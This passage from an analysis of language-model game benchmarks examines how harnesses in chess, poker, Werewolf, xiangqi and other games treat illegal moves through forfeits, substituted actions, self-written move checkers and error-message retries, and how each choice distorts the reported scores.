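Suppose two models each start 100 episodes. One finishes 90 of them with an average quality of 40, and the other finishes 45 with an average quality of 80. Both have a clemscore of 36, although the first follows the rules reliably but plays poorly, and the second plays well when it finishes. As with ChessBench's coherence score, readers can see this difference only if the two factors are reported separately.

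With a single game, the clemscore equals the average quality over all episodes, with aborted episodes counted as zero. With several games, the two can differ widely, because the benchmark averages the share of episodes played and the quality across games before multiplying the two averages. Suppose a model finishes every episode of one game with a quality of 20, and a fifth of the episodes of another with a quality of 100. Its average share played is 60% and its average quality is 60, so its clemscore is 36. If aborted episodes counted as zero, it would score 20 in each game and 20 overall. The clemscore is higher because the quality of 100 has full weight in the average, even though the model finished only a fifth of that game's episodes.

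Quality can also be misleading on its own, because a model may abort mainly in the hardest episodes. Two models' quality scores can be compared fairly only on episodes that both finished.

If a model finishes very few games, a benchmark may have no useful score for the quality of its moves. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes an arena, apparently for tic-tac-toe, in which one illegal or malformed reply forfeits the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, forfeited 121 of its 160 games. The paper lists the model's move quality as "not measurable", but it still received an Elo rating of 1287.

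After reinforcement learning on single moves, the same model forfeited none of its 154 games and was rated 1525. It chose an optimal move 77% of the time. The 238-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 80%, but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better moves. In clembench's terms, the share of games played to completion rose from 24% to 100%, while the change in quality is unknown.

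### Game Reasoning Arena: an episode without a winner

Game Reasoning Arena runs language models on OpenSpiel, a library of games for AI research. According to Game Reasoning Arena's *Game Loop & Environment Design*, the harness gives each player a numbered list of legal actions. If a model picks a number not on the list, the harness logs the illegal move and ends the episode early, with no retry.

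Apparently neither player gets credit for such a game. In a typical game, both players' rewards stay at 0 until the end, when the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. The documented code stops before assigning these rewards and adds no penalty, so both players would finish with 0, as in a draw, unless a later step in the analysis corrects it.

This would help a model that is losing, since an illegal move in a lost position would score better than any legal one. Suppose a model would win 20% of its games and lose the rest, for an average reward of −0.6. If it makes an illegal move in a random half of its games, its average rises to −0.3. Its opponent's average drops from 0.6 to 0.3, even though the opponent followed the rules throughout.

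clembench also gives no winner for an aborted episode, but it lowers the share played, so the failure still costs the model something. Game Reasoning Arena could achieve the same by reporting the number of episodes each model cut short. Its log already records which player made the illegal move.

### AutoHarness: a model writes its own move checker

Some MindGames teams dealt with illegal moves by adding code to their agents. The team STARS had its model write small programs to check a move before playing it, so a check could be wrong if the model misunderstood the rule. The STARS agent made no errors in 105 games of Colonel Blotto, where the check is simple arithmetic, but gave an illegal clue in 17 of 69 games of Codenames.

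Lou and colleagues applied this approach systematically. They started from the finding that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Game Arena's chess came from illegal moves. They had the same model write a checker for each of 145 TextArena games, leaving out nine that involve free conversation, such as Codenames and Mafia. They also removed the list of legal moves from some games, because the code could have copied from it.

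The model writes two functions in the programming language Python. `propose_action` reads the board and suggests a move, and `is_legal_action` reads the board and a move and decides whether the move is legal. The method then improves them in a loop:

1. The program plays the game in ten parallel copies, for up to 1,000 steps, with moves from the code. A run stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
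2. A component called the critic takes up to five of the failed steps and combines their error messages.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the code, the boards and the errors, and rewrites the functions. If the checker approved a move that the game rejected, the model revises both functions. If the checker correctly disapproved, it revises only the function that proposes moves.
4. The program stores the new version in a tree of all the versions so far and picks one to refine next. It favours versions with a high share of legal moves, but sometimes tries one that it has tested less.
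5. The loop ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

This took an average of 14.5 rounds across 32 games that Lou and colleagues examined more closely, but 64 rounds for chess and 62 for Othello. All four versions of Colonel Blotto took one round each, which suggests that Odyssean's agent could easily have avoided its 77 forfeits.

In new test runs, every move was legal in all 145 games. Many of these are variants, including 13 versions of the dice game Pig and nine of the number puzzle 2048, so there are only about 55 distinct games.

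### What the checker does in actual play

During play, Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses a move. If the checker rejects it, the model gets a warning that the move was illegal and tries again. Only moves that the checker approves reach the game.

Lou and colleagues tested this agent in 16 one-player and 16 two-player games. Against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did better in nine of the two-player games and won 56.3% of all matches, while Pro won 38.2%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a checker, it won 64.8%. The paper does not separate wins through play from wins by forfeit, so part of the agent's lead over Pro may come from Pro's illegal moves.

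In the one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone. The table shows the share of legal moves and the average reward over 20 matches for selected games.

| Game | Rounds to write the checker | Legal, Flash alone | Legal, with checker | Reward, Flash alone | Reward, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1 | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
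| Rush Hour | 3 | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 3 | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Minesweeper | 11 | 88.7% | 100.0% | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Lights Out | 1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.730 | 0.840 |
| Secretary | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| Bandit | 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.398 | 0.208 |

Two puzzles in which Flash alone made many illegal moves, Peg Jump and Rush Hour, account for about two thirds of the total improvement over Flash alone. With the checker, the reward also rose by about 0.1 in Lights Out and Secretary, although Flash alone made no illegal moves in either game. In Bandit, the reward fell by almost 0.2. With only 20 matches per game, chance can easily produce differences of this size, so the small overall lead over Pro is uncertain.

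The checker also let some illegal moves through in seven of the 16 one-player games, even though it had scored 100% on those games in the tests. A likely reason is that the training runs used moves from the code's own `propose_action`. A checker can correctly approve all of those and still accept a strange illegal move that only the language model would produce.

The opposite mistake, rejecting legal moves, would be harder to notice. A chess checker that lacked the castling rule would reject every attempt to castle, but all the moves it approved could still be legal. Lou and colleagues describe corrections only for moves that turned out to be illegal, so the loop might not repair such a checker. *ChessArena* avoided this problem in its test of single pieces by measuring recall as well as precision. Measuring recall would also show whether AutoHarness's checkers reject legal moves.

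The prompt may also have made the models without a checker look worse. It tells the player to choose from the valid moves "listed in the game information", and Lou and colleagues used it in all their experiments, including on games from which they had removed the list.

### Does the model know the rules?

The results could mean that Gemini 2.5 Flash knows the rules, as its code shows, but doesn't always apply them. They could also mean that the model doesn't know which moves are legal when it has to choose one, and that the filter hides this.

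Peg Jump, in which the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, is the best evidence that the model knows the rules. Flash needed only one round to write a checker that passed the tests, but when it played on its own, almost a third of its moves were illegal. Misreading the board, or losing track of it partway through a line of reasoning, explains those moves much better than not knowing the rule does. Code that works on thousands of new positions is also stronger evidence of knowing the rules than a series of legal moves, which a model could partly produce from memory.

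Chess supports this view less well, because the model needed 64 rounds, each with examples of its mistakes and the game's error messages. It knew most of the rules beforehand, but the finished checker also contains what it learned from those corrections. The number of rounds is a useful measurement because a checker finished in one round is better evidence of what the model already knew than one that took 64.

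The case for the filter view is that the model itself has not changed. Without the checker, Flash would again make illegal moves on a third of its turns in Peg Jump. The agents that Huang and Ontañón trained with a mask similarly depended on it, although the game supplied their mask and Flash wrote its own checker.

The two views are compatible, because a model may be able to state a rule yet fail to follow it during a game. For a user who wants an agent that finishes its games, the checker is a legitimate part of the agent, and MindGames rightly allowed such additions. But the combined agent's rating should not count as a measure of how reliably the model follows rules by itself. To measure that, the harness can log each move the model suggests before passing it to the checker.

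Lou and colleagues also tested a version in which Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a program that chooses every move, so no language model is used during play. The training rewards good results as well as legal moves. In the 16 one-player games, the programs made no illegal moves and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. They cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

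The program's lead over GPT-5.2 depends on Peg Jump, where the program scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429. Without that game, GPT-5.2 would be slightly ahead. Peg Jump was also the only game in which GPT-5.2 at high effort made more than a tiny share of illegal moves (22%). It made none in 14 of the other 15 games, so a checker would have been of little use to a model of that strength outside Peg Jump.

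## Poker, Werewolf and random moves: playing on with a substituted action

When a model runs out of attempts, a harness can play a legal action in the model's place and continue the game. Kaggle Game Arena does this in poker and Werewolf, but in its chess a model loses the game after a fourth failed attempt. Under substitution, the penalty for an illegal action depends on which action the harness plays instead.

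### The price of an illegal action in poker

Game Arena's models play heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Both players start each hand with 200 chips. The player "on the button" pays a small blind of 1 chip, and the opponent pays a big blind of 2. The harness describes the hand so far but doesn't list the legal actions, so the model has to work out whether it may check (stay in without betting) and how large a raise must be.

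After an illegal action, the model gets one retry. If the second reply is also illegal, the harness plays a check when there is no bet to answer and otherwise folds, which gives up the hand and any chips the model has already bet.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 20,000 hands. They dealt every hand twice, with the players' cards and seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The score is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands. The last column shows how often each model opened with a raise when it was on the button.

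| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands | 95% interval | Raised on the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 40 to 54 | 91.8% |
| o3 | 29.7 | 22 to 38 | 87.4% |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 15 to 39 | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 12 to 24 | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 | 6 to 20 | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 | 0 to 12 | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 52.8% |
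| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 98.3% |

A simple calculation, which is not in the technical report, shows how little an illegal action can cost here. Suppose a model never gives a legal action, so the harness substitutes all of them. On the button, it still has half a big blind to match, so the harness folds and it loses half a big blind. In the other seat, it can lose only the one big blind it has already paid, because the harness never bets another chip. With 50 hands in each seat, the most it can lose is

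50 × 0.5 + 50 × 1 = 75 big blinds per 100 hands

GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds. It would have lost at least about 20 fewer if it had never given a legal action. An illegal action in poker can therefore hurt a model less than a bad legal one, while in Game Arena's chess it can lose the whole game.

A hand printed in the technical report is a small example of this. GPT-5 mini held two tens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up with two pairs, queens and fours. In the last round of betting, Claude bet 10 chips, and GPT-5 mini called and lost 20 chips in all. If GPT-5 mini had instead given two illegal replies, the harness would have folded its hand, and it would have lost 10 fewer chips, or 5 big blinds.

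The rule is expensive for a player with good cards. Earlier in the same hand, Claude faced a bet of 4 chips. With two illegal replies there, it would have lost 6 chips instead of winning 20, a difference of 13 big blinds.

The limit of 75 applies only if the harness substitutes every action. If a model raises and the harness then folds for it, the model loses everything it has bet so far, and some of GPT-5 mini's losses could have happened this way. But GPT-5 mini chose almost all of its opening actions on the button itself. A substituted opening action there is always a fold, and GPT-5 mini raised 98.3% of the time, so the harness can have folded for it in at most 1.7% of those hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its losses to playing nearly every hand without the skill to handle the later rounds.

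Gemini 3 Pro, the best chess player in the same report, lost money at poker because it folded too often. The published statistics don't separate the model's own folds from any the harness substituted for illegal actions. Nearly all of them were almost certainly the model's own, since it rarely makes illegal moves in chess, but only the action logs could confirm this.

### What silence costs in Werewolf

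Game Arena's Werewolf has eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other's identity. The other six are the village team: a Seer who learns one player's role each night, a Doctor who can protect one player each night, and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves try to kill a player every night. During the day, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as there are players left on the village team.

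Every reply must contain private reasoning and a public action in JSON, a structured text format. The harness accepts replies with small formatting errors. If the game record has grown too long for the model, the harness cuts the oldest quarter and prompts it again, so after a retry the model may no longer see what the others said early on. A model that keeps giving unreadable replies passes its turn, which the rules always allow. The technical report doesn't give the number of retries.

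Passing hurts a player much more in some situations than in others. Kelly describes the game as a test of communication and negotiation, and each player may speak at most twice a day. Suppose the Seer has identified a werewolf on the first night, but both of its speeches the next day are unreadable. If the village exiles nobody and the werewolves then choose a victim at random, the Seer has a one-in-five chance of being the target. If it is killed, the village may never learn what it found.

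A missed vote can also change the day's result. After the first killing, seven players are normally left. If four of them vote to exile a werewolf and three vote to exile a villager, the werewolf is exiled. If one of the four passes, the vote is tied and nobody is exiled, so the village faces the next night with two werewolves instead of one.

In an earlier version of the rules, a tie led to a random exile. When Gemini 3 Pro played every role in test games, the village won 72.4% of games under that version and 60.6% after the designers abolished random exile and fixed the speaking and voting order. Because both changes were made at once, the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the ties, but the result is consistent with tied votes hurting the village's chances.

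A werewolf may lose little by staying silent, because a player who says nothing can't contradict itself, although the others may find the silence suspicious. Nobody appears to have measured these effects in Game Arena. An experiment could delete valid speeches at random and measure how often the speaker's team still wins, separately for each role. Simply comparing games with and without passed turns would be misleading, because unreadable replies may be more common in long or difficult games.

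Across 31,472 games among eight models, Gemini 3 Pro came first and GPT-5 mini last. They were 151 points apart on an Elo-style scale, which gives Gemini an expected score of about 70% against GPT-5 mini. The official rating also breaks down each model's performance by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as Seer, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. Unreadable speeches from the Seer would produce the same pattern, and readers can't rule that out without a count of passed turns.

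### Dynomight's chess experiments of 2024

In board games, the usual substitute is a random legal move. A well-known early example is a set of chess games that the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight ran in November 2024. Dynomight gave OpenAI's models up to ten attempts to produce a legal move and, if they all failed, played a random legal move for them. A reader quotes this method in a comment under Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024).

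Dynomight could run the open models directly and used a grammar, a formal description of the permitted output, to restrict them to legal moves. These models needed neither retries nor random moves, so the comparison between open and closed models mixed two ways of handling illegal moves.

Most of the models played very badly under either rule. Dataconomy reported that Llama 3.2 3B lost all 50 of its games against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest setting. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which played surprisingly well. Random moves can't explain its success, because 99.6% of its moves on the chessbenchllm leaderboard are legal, so it would hardly ever fail ten times in a row.

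The quoted description doesn't include a count of the random moves, but we can roughly estimate how often they occur if we assume the attempts are independent. If half of a model's attempts are illegal, all ten fail on about one turn in 1,000. If 80% are illegal, all ten fail on 11% of turns, or about four random moves in a 40-turn game. The true numbers could be much higher because models often repeat the same mistake in the same position, as GPT-4.1 did in *ChessArena*.

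A grammar can also change a move, though less obviously. It works like the action masks of older game programs, but it acts on each piece of text as the model writes it. In the endgame from the first section, Black has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5 against a lone king on h3. If the model starts to write the illegal move Kg3, the grammar permits only the five legal king moves after the "K", so the model can no longer give checkmate with the rook. If a harness had instead rejected Kg3 as a whole, the model could have chosen the rook on its second attempt.

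Dynomight soon found that the prompt mattered too. Willison (2024) summarises a follow-up in which GPT-4o came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct once the prompt included three worked examples and had the model repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. So the poor scores in the first experiment understated what the models of 2024 could do. Current models play far better, and these results are now mainly of historical interest.

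### One random move in a won endgame

A player with random substitution is a mixture of the model and a random mover. Suppose that in a given position all the model's attempts fail with probability q, that there are n legal moves, and that the model chooses move a with probability m(a) when it does give a legal move. The move that reaches the board is then a with probability

P(a) = (1 − q) × m(a) + q / n

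In the endgame above, Black has 15 legal moves, one of which, Rh5#, is checkmate. If the model fails completely 30% of the time and otherwise finds the checkmate 80% of the time, the mixture of model and random moves plays it with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 / 15, or 58%. The random moves contribute two of those percentage points.

If the random move isn't the checkmate, Black is still winning, because none of the other 14 moves stalemates White or lets White take the rook. A model that runs out of attempts once here and then plays competently will still win, instead of forfeiting as it would in Game Arena's chess.

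A small change makes the random move dangerous. Remove the pawn, and put Black's king on e3 and White's on g4, where it attacks the rook on f5. Black has 20 legal moves. Thirteen keep the rook safe and the game won, but seven let White take it, which leaves two bare kings and a draw. If the model would win every game in which it keeps the rook, one random move reduces its expected score from 1 to

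13/20 × 1 + 7/20 × ½ = 0.825

That is a real penalty, but still much milder than a forfeit.

Substitution can even help a model when it gets the rules wrong. Ignoring a check is a common mistake in Game Arena's chess, and a player in check often has only two or three legal moves. A random choice among them has a good chance of being the best move, and if only one move is legal, the harness is certain to pick it.

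### Legal moves that lose to a random player

Replacing illegal moves with random ones helps a model that plays worse than chance. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) found such models using a strategy game called hexfolk, in which two players draw their strength from cities, buy units and try to capture each other's capital within 30 rounds. Lucca wrote the game in November 2026, so no model could have seen its rules in training.

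A player can take several actions before ending the turn. If an action is illegal or unreadable, or if no reply arrives within 60 seconds, the harness logs the failure and ends the turn instead. A model that makes an early mistake therefore loses its remaining actions for that turn.

Lucca tested two small language models, each in a free-text version that wrote its own action and a restricted version that had to pick a number from a list of the legal actions. The restricted version's output format allowed no other numbers. Lucca also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each played 50 games against an opponent that moved at random and 50 against a simple program that follows a short list of priorities.

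| Player | Invalid decisions | Against random mover (won–lost–drawn) | Against simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | 98% | 0–50–0 | 0–50–0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, restricted | 0% | 5–37–8 | 0–50–0 |
| Ministral 3B, free text | 98% | 0–50–0 | 0–50–0 |
| Ministral 3B, restricted | 0% | 1–47–2 | 0–50–0 |
| Gemini Decision | 0% | 40–9–1 | 0–50–0 |
| Nimble Decision | 0% | 50–0–0 | 20–27–3 |

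Lucca had predicted in writing that the restricted models would beat the random mover. They clearly lost, although they never made an illegal move. One reason may be that they ended their turns too soon. Not counting the action that ends a turn, they averaged 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn, while the random mover averaged 2.8.

The order of the list was not the cause. Lucca had a separately hosted copy of the Llama model play again with the list shuffled at every decision, and it still did not beat the random mover. It picked the first option 62% of the time. The first option in a shuffled list is a random legal action, so on most decisions the model's play was close to random.

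Restricting the output gives a clean measure of strategy, because a loss can't come from an illegal move, but it doesn't show whether a model knows the rules. The free-text results give at least some evidence of that. Attempts to train a unit in an occupied city made up 75% of the Llama model's invalid actions and 43% of Ministral's, even though the prompt prohibited this.

The harness replaced 98% of a free-text model's decisions with a pass, so the model was practically a program that passes every turn. The restricted versions beat the free-text versions of the same models by 41 games to 5 and 38 to 10. If the harness had substituted random legal actions, the free-text versions would have played almost like the random mover, which easily beats the restricted versions. The ranking of the two versions would probably have reversed without any change to the models.

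Lucca tested only small models, and a frontier model would be unlikely to fail on 98% of its decisions. But the results show that a substitute can play better or worse than the model it replaces, so a designer can't assume that substitution is a penalty.

### When playing on is worth it

Substitution is practical because it lets games finish. In Game Arena's poker, eight of the ten models completed all 180,000 planned hands, and the other two were each 64 short. Opponents still had to play the hands out, whereas a chess player whose opponent forfeits on the third move gets a full point after playing only a few moves.

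Retrying until the model gives a legal move is not a safe alternative. *LLM-Gomoku* (2025), which describes a system that plays five in a row, reports that repeated attempts led to endless loops and crashes as the board filled up. The system instead has the model score each legal point around its intended move, then plays the one with the highest score. This keeps the substitute close to the model's plan, but the extra scoring may also produce a better move than the model would have found without it.

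Games with many players need substitution most, because one player's forfeit can spoil the game for everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games in *MINDGAMES*, where the harness turns an invalid decision into "cooperate", games averaged 10.0 turns in both stages of the competition, which suggests that almost none ended early. In contrast, its Secret Mafia games, in which a second invalid vote eliminated the player, averaged 5.4 turns in the final, well below the length of a normal game.

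Defaulting to "cooperate" can put an agent at a disadvantage, though. An agent that meant to defect but wrote its decision badly will cooperate instead, and lose points to any opponents who defect. Defaults in other games have similar biases. *Mastering Da Vinci Code* (2025) compares agents in a game of guessing hidden tiles. When a language model gives an illegal or unreadable reply, the harness normally places the drawn tile without a guess, and makes a random legal guess only as a last resort. The prompt tells the model to prioritize guessing, so the default goes against the designers' advice.

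The main objection is that the rating partly measures the harness. If a harness makes one move in ten, the rating describes a combination of model and harness that exists only inside that benchmark. One reader of Hackaday's article made a similar complaint about Dynomight's restricted models. The reader argued that illegal moves are the main problem when a language model plays chess, so a test that makes them impossible does not fairly assess playing strength.

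The objection is weaker if the benchmark publishes how often it stepped in. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play video games, reports an invalid action rate next to its main scores:

invalid action rate = 1 − valid actions / proposed actions

It also distinguishes replies with no usable command from commands that aren't permitted. Readers can then see whether a model achieved a good score through its own actions rather than substituted ones.

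In team games, a single overall replacement rate may not be enough. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran nine-player Werewolf games with the same model controlling every player. When they gave the players running estimates of who the werewolves were, the village side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 pairs of games. Their harness replaces failed replies with a safe legal action, and they warn that these replacements may affect the two sides unequally. They therefore log every replacement and analyse games with clearly different failure rates separately. Otherwise, extra failed replies caused by a busy server could look like a change in strategy.

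Designers can also replay a sample of games from the point of each failure with a different substitute, such as a random bet instead of a fold. If the ranking stays the same, the choice of substitute probably matters little.

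## What an error message does to the next attempt

Most of the harnesses described so far let the model retry at least once before forfeiting the game or substituting a move. A retry only helps if the model writes something different, and the text the harness adds after a rejection may affect whether it does. In Game Arena's chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add a single line without explaining the rejection, while Kolasani and colleagues quote the illegal move and add the position in FEN. Two studies from October 2026 measured what models do after a rejection, one with large commercial and open models and the other with very small models whose probabilities the researcher could read directly.

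### Chinese chess with and without the board

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduces XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess (xiangqi) endgames in which Red can force checkmate. A language model plays Red against a strong engine and has to win within 40 moves, counting both sides. Twelve models played every endgame three times in each of two settings, for a total of 8,568 trials.

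Chinese chess has several rules that are easy to break by accident. A cannon can capture only by jumping over exactly one piece, a neighbouring piece can block a horse, and the two kings may not face each other along an open file.

In the sighted setting, the harness sends the board, the FEN and a list of legal moves after every move, and resends the list after an illegal move. The model can also try a line of moves on a copy of the board. In the restricted setting, the harness shows the board only at the start. After that it reports the moves and captures, and the model gets no list of legal moves or copy of the board.

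According to the paper's main text, a model fails after more than three consecutive illegal moves. The appendix gives a limit of three rejected actions per turn, and the restricted prompt includes a warning that three illegal moves mean a forfeit. The counts fit a limit of three. Mistral Large 3 lost about 335 restricted trials through invalid or missing commands and had 1,052 moves rejected, or roughly three per loss. The main text's rule would have required at least four per loss, or more than 1,300 in total. A model therefore almost certainly gets two retries per turn, as in LLM Chess.

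The table shows percentages of trials for six models and the average of all 12 models. The last column gives the share of illegal moves in the restricted setting that the model corrected.

| Model | Won, sighted | Won, restricted | Command losses, sighted | Command losses, restricted | Corrected, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 93.3 |
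| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2 | 2.8 | 25.5 | 3.4 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 88.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 93.8 | 4.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 93.8 | 4.6 |
| All 12 models | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 38.9 |

Losses through invalid or missing commands rose from 2.7% of sighted trials to 27.6% of restricted ones. The increase in illegal moves was even steeper. Only 12 sighted trials ended because the model used up its limit of rejected actions, compared with 1,178 restricted ones. In the other 105 sighted losses of this kind, the model had repeatedly failed to give any command, and Qwen 3.7 Max accounts for at least 79 of them.

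Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 contribute about half of the restricted average. Without them, it would be 14.4%.

Chai and colleagues count an illegal move as corrected if the model plays a legal one within its next three actions on the same turn. The first four models in the table corrected at least 88% of their illegal moves in both settings. In the restricted setting, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 corrected fewer than 5%, and the other ten models together corrected about 58%.

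In the sighted setting, where they could copy from the list of legal moves, the 12 models corrected 87.9% of their illegal moves.

### A prompt that described the wrong position

The restricted prompt was a general prompt for playing without sight of the board, and it listed the pieces' starting squares in a normal game. The first message then showed the actual endgame. Of the 3,304 moves the harness rejected on the first turn, 70.5% would have been legal only in the normal starting position. In the sighted setting, the figure was 2.6%.

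Mistakes about the position probably explain many of the failed corrections. A message that a move was illegal doesn't fix such a mistake, so the next move is likely to fail too. Mistral Large 3 forfeited 310 of its 357 restricted trials before making a single move, and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 313. The strongest models usually recovered with the same prompt, so the correct board in the first message was enough for them.

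A programming error also made every message report that there was no check, even when there was one. This could have caused further illegal moves, since a player in check must respond to it. Sighted models could still avoid such moves by choosing from the legal-move list, which restricted models did not have.

Chai and colleagues later ran a controlled comparison with correct reports of check and a single prompt, adapted only to the information and tools available. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 endgames and GPT-5.5 on 21. Each model had won each of its endgames at least once in the sighted setting.

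| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro: won | Gemini 3.1 Pro: moves rejected | GPT-5.5: won | GPT-5.5: moves rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board updates and tools | 48.3% | 1.7% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| Board updates only | 33.3% | 0.7% | 25.4% | 1.9% |
| Tools only | 35.0% | 4.0% | 34.9% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 41.7% | 6.9% | 38.1% | 3.6% |

Without updates or tools, Gemini and GPT-5.5 won almost as often as they did with both. In the original restricted setting, Gemini had won 20.0% of the same endgames and GPT-5.5 had won 9.5%. Most of the drop in that setting therefore came from the prompt and feedback, not from the missing board alone.

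Hiding the board made illegal moves more common, but they remained rare enough for these two models to correct nearly all of them. The comparison didn't include the weaker models, so it can't show how many of their forfeits the faulty prompt caused.

The sighted trials also give some evidence of how well the models apply the rules without a list. To try out a line on the copied board, a model has to supply both sides' moves, but the list covers only the first move. One-move lines were legal 96.3% of the time, while lines of three or four moves were fully legal only 47.6% of the time. If each move had a 96.3% chance of being legal, about 86% of four-move lines would have been fully legal. The comparison is rough because different models tried lines of different lengths, but it suggests that sighted models relied heavily on the list.

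### Corrective gain

After an illegal move, a model might choose a different move even without an error message, so a high correction rate doesn't show that the message helped. Measuring its effect requires comparing the same model in the same position with and without the message. Gumaan (2026) did this in *Feedback That Backfires in Games* with eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models played Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

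A harness normally keeps a record of the failed attempt: the move the model wrote, followed by the error message. Gumaan measures how this record changes the probability that the model will write the same move again. Let a be the failed move and C the text before the attempt. The corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, failure message)

The gain is positive when the record makes a repeat of the failed move less likely, as the harness's designer would hope, and negative when it makes a repeat more likely.

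The record could raise the probability of a repeat in two ways. Language models tend to repeat text that is already in front of them, so the presence of the move may be enough. The meaning of the error message may also have an effect. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Move received", and calculated

copying = log P(a | C, a, neutral message) − log P(a | C)

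meaning = log P(a | C, a, failure message) − log P(a | C, a, neutral message)

−G = copying + meaning

Suppose a model playing Connect Four gives column 4, which is full, a probability of 2%. After the model writes "4" and receives the neutral message, the probability is 7%. If it instead receives the message that the column is full, the probability is 8%. The copying term is log(7/2), or 1.25, and the meaning term is log(8/7), or 0.13. The gain is −1.39, so the record makes the illegal move four times as likely.

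These are natural logarithms, measured in nats. Gumaan mostly divides the gain by the number of tokens in the move, because longer moves otherwise produce larger figures.

### Moves a model would not have chosen

For the main test, Gumaan altered correct moves so that they failed, for example by choosing a neighbouring column. Every model was given the same failed moves, so their results are comparable. The average gain was −1.38 nats per token, which means the record typically made each token of the failed move about four times as likely. Copying contributed 1.34 nats of this effect and meaning only 0.04, and the interval for meaning includes zero.

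Four of the eight models had a clearly negative gain, three had unclear results, and Llama 3.2 1B became less likely to repeat the move. Qwen3-0.6B had by far the largest negative gain, −5.45. Without it, the average would be about −0.70, half the published figure.

The gain also varied with the type of failure. It was −1.61 for illegal moves and −0.39 for legal moves that lost the game or made the puzzle unsolvable, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero. A record of an illegal move could therefore lead a small model to repeat it, even when a record of a blunder would not.

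But many of the altered moves were ones a model would hardly ever play. In 48% of the tests, the model had given the failed move a probability below 1%. In a benchmark, the harness rejects moves that the model has written, and the model has usually given those a high probability.

### The model's own likely errors

Gumaan therefore also tested failed moves that each model had ranked among its top three choices. The average gain for these moves was +1.34 nats per token, which matches the size of the copying term only by coincidence. The record typically cut the probability of each token to about a quarter, so it helped with errors of this kind.

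These opposite results fit a single pattern. Once the failed move is in the record, its probability depends much less on how likely it was before, so a very unlikely move becomes more likely and a very likely one becomes less likely.

The table shows how often each model would have written the failed move if it had always chosen the most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding.

| Probability of the move before the attempt | Before the attempt | After the usual record | After a description without the move |
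|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

The record prevented many repeats of the moves the models strongly favoured, but 38% remained. A second attempt is clearly worthwhile, although it is not independent of the first.

Some of this improvement could be a statistical effect of selecting moves with an unusually high probability, which tends to fall after any change to the text. The description also changes the text and reports the same failure, but it prevented fewer repeats of strongly favoured moves, so writing out the failed move did help in those cases.

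### Six ways to ask again

Gumaan compared several ways of reporting a failure, using three of the small models. The second column in the table shows how each way typically changed the probability of the failed move, relative to the usual record. The third column shows how many failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failed move in games that two of the models played freely, with greedy decoding. A dash means Gumaan gives no result for that test.

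| What the harness does | Probability of the failed move | Repeats in free play |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the usual record | reference | 72% |
| Adds an instruction not to repeat failed moves | × 1.03 | 71% |
| Describes the failure without the move | × 0.44 | 75% |
| Quotes the move in the error message | × 2.2 | – |
| Deletes the failed attempt and asks again | – | 94% |
| Keeps the record and bans failed moves | – | 3% |

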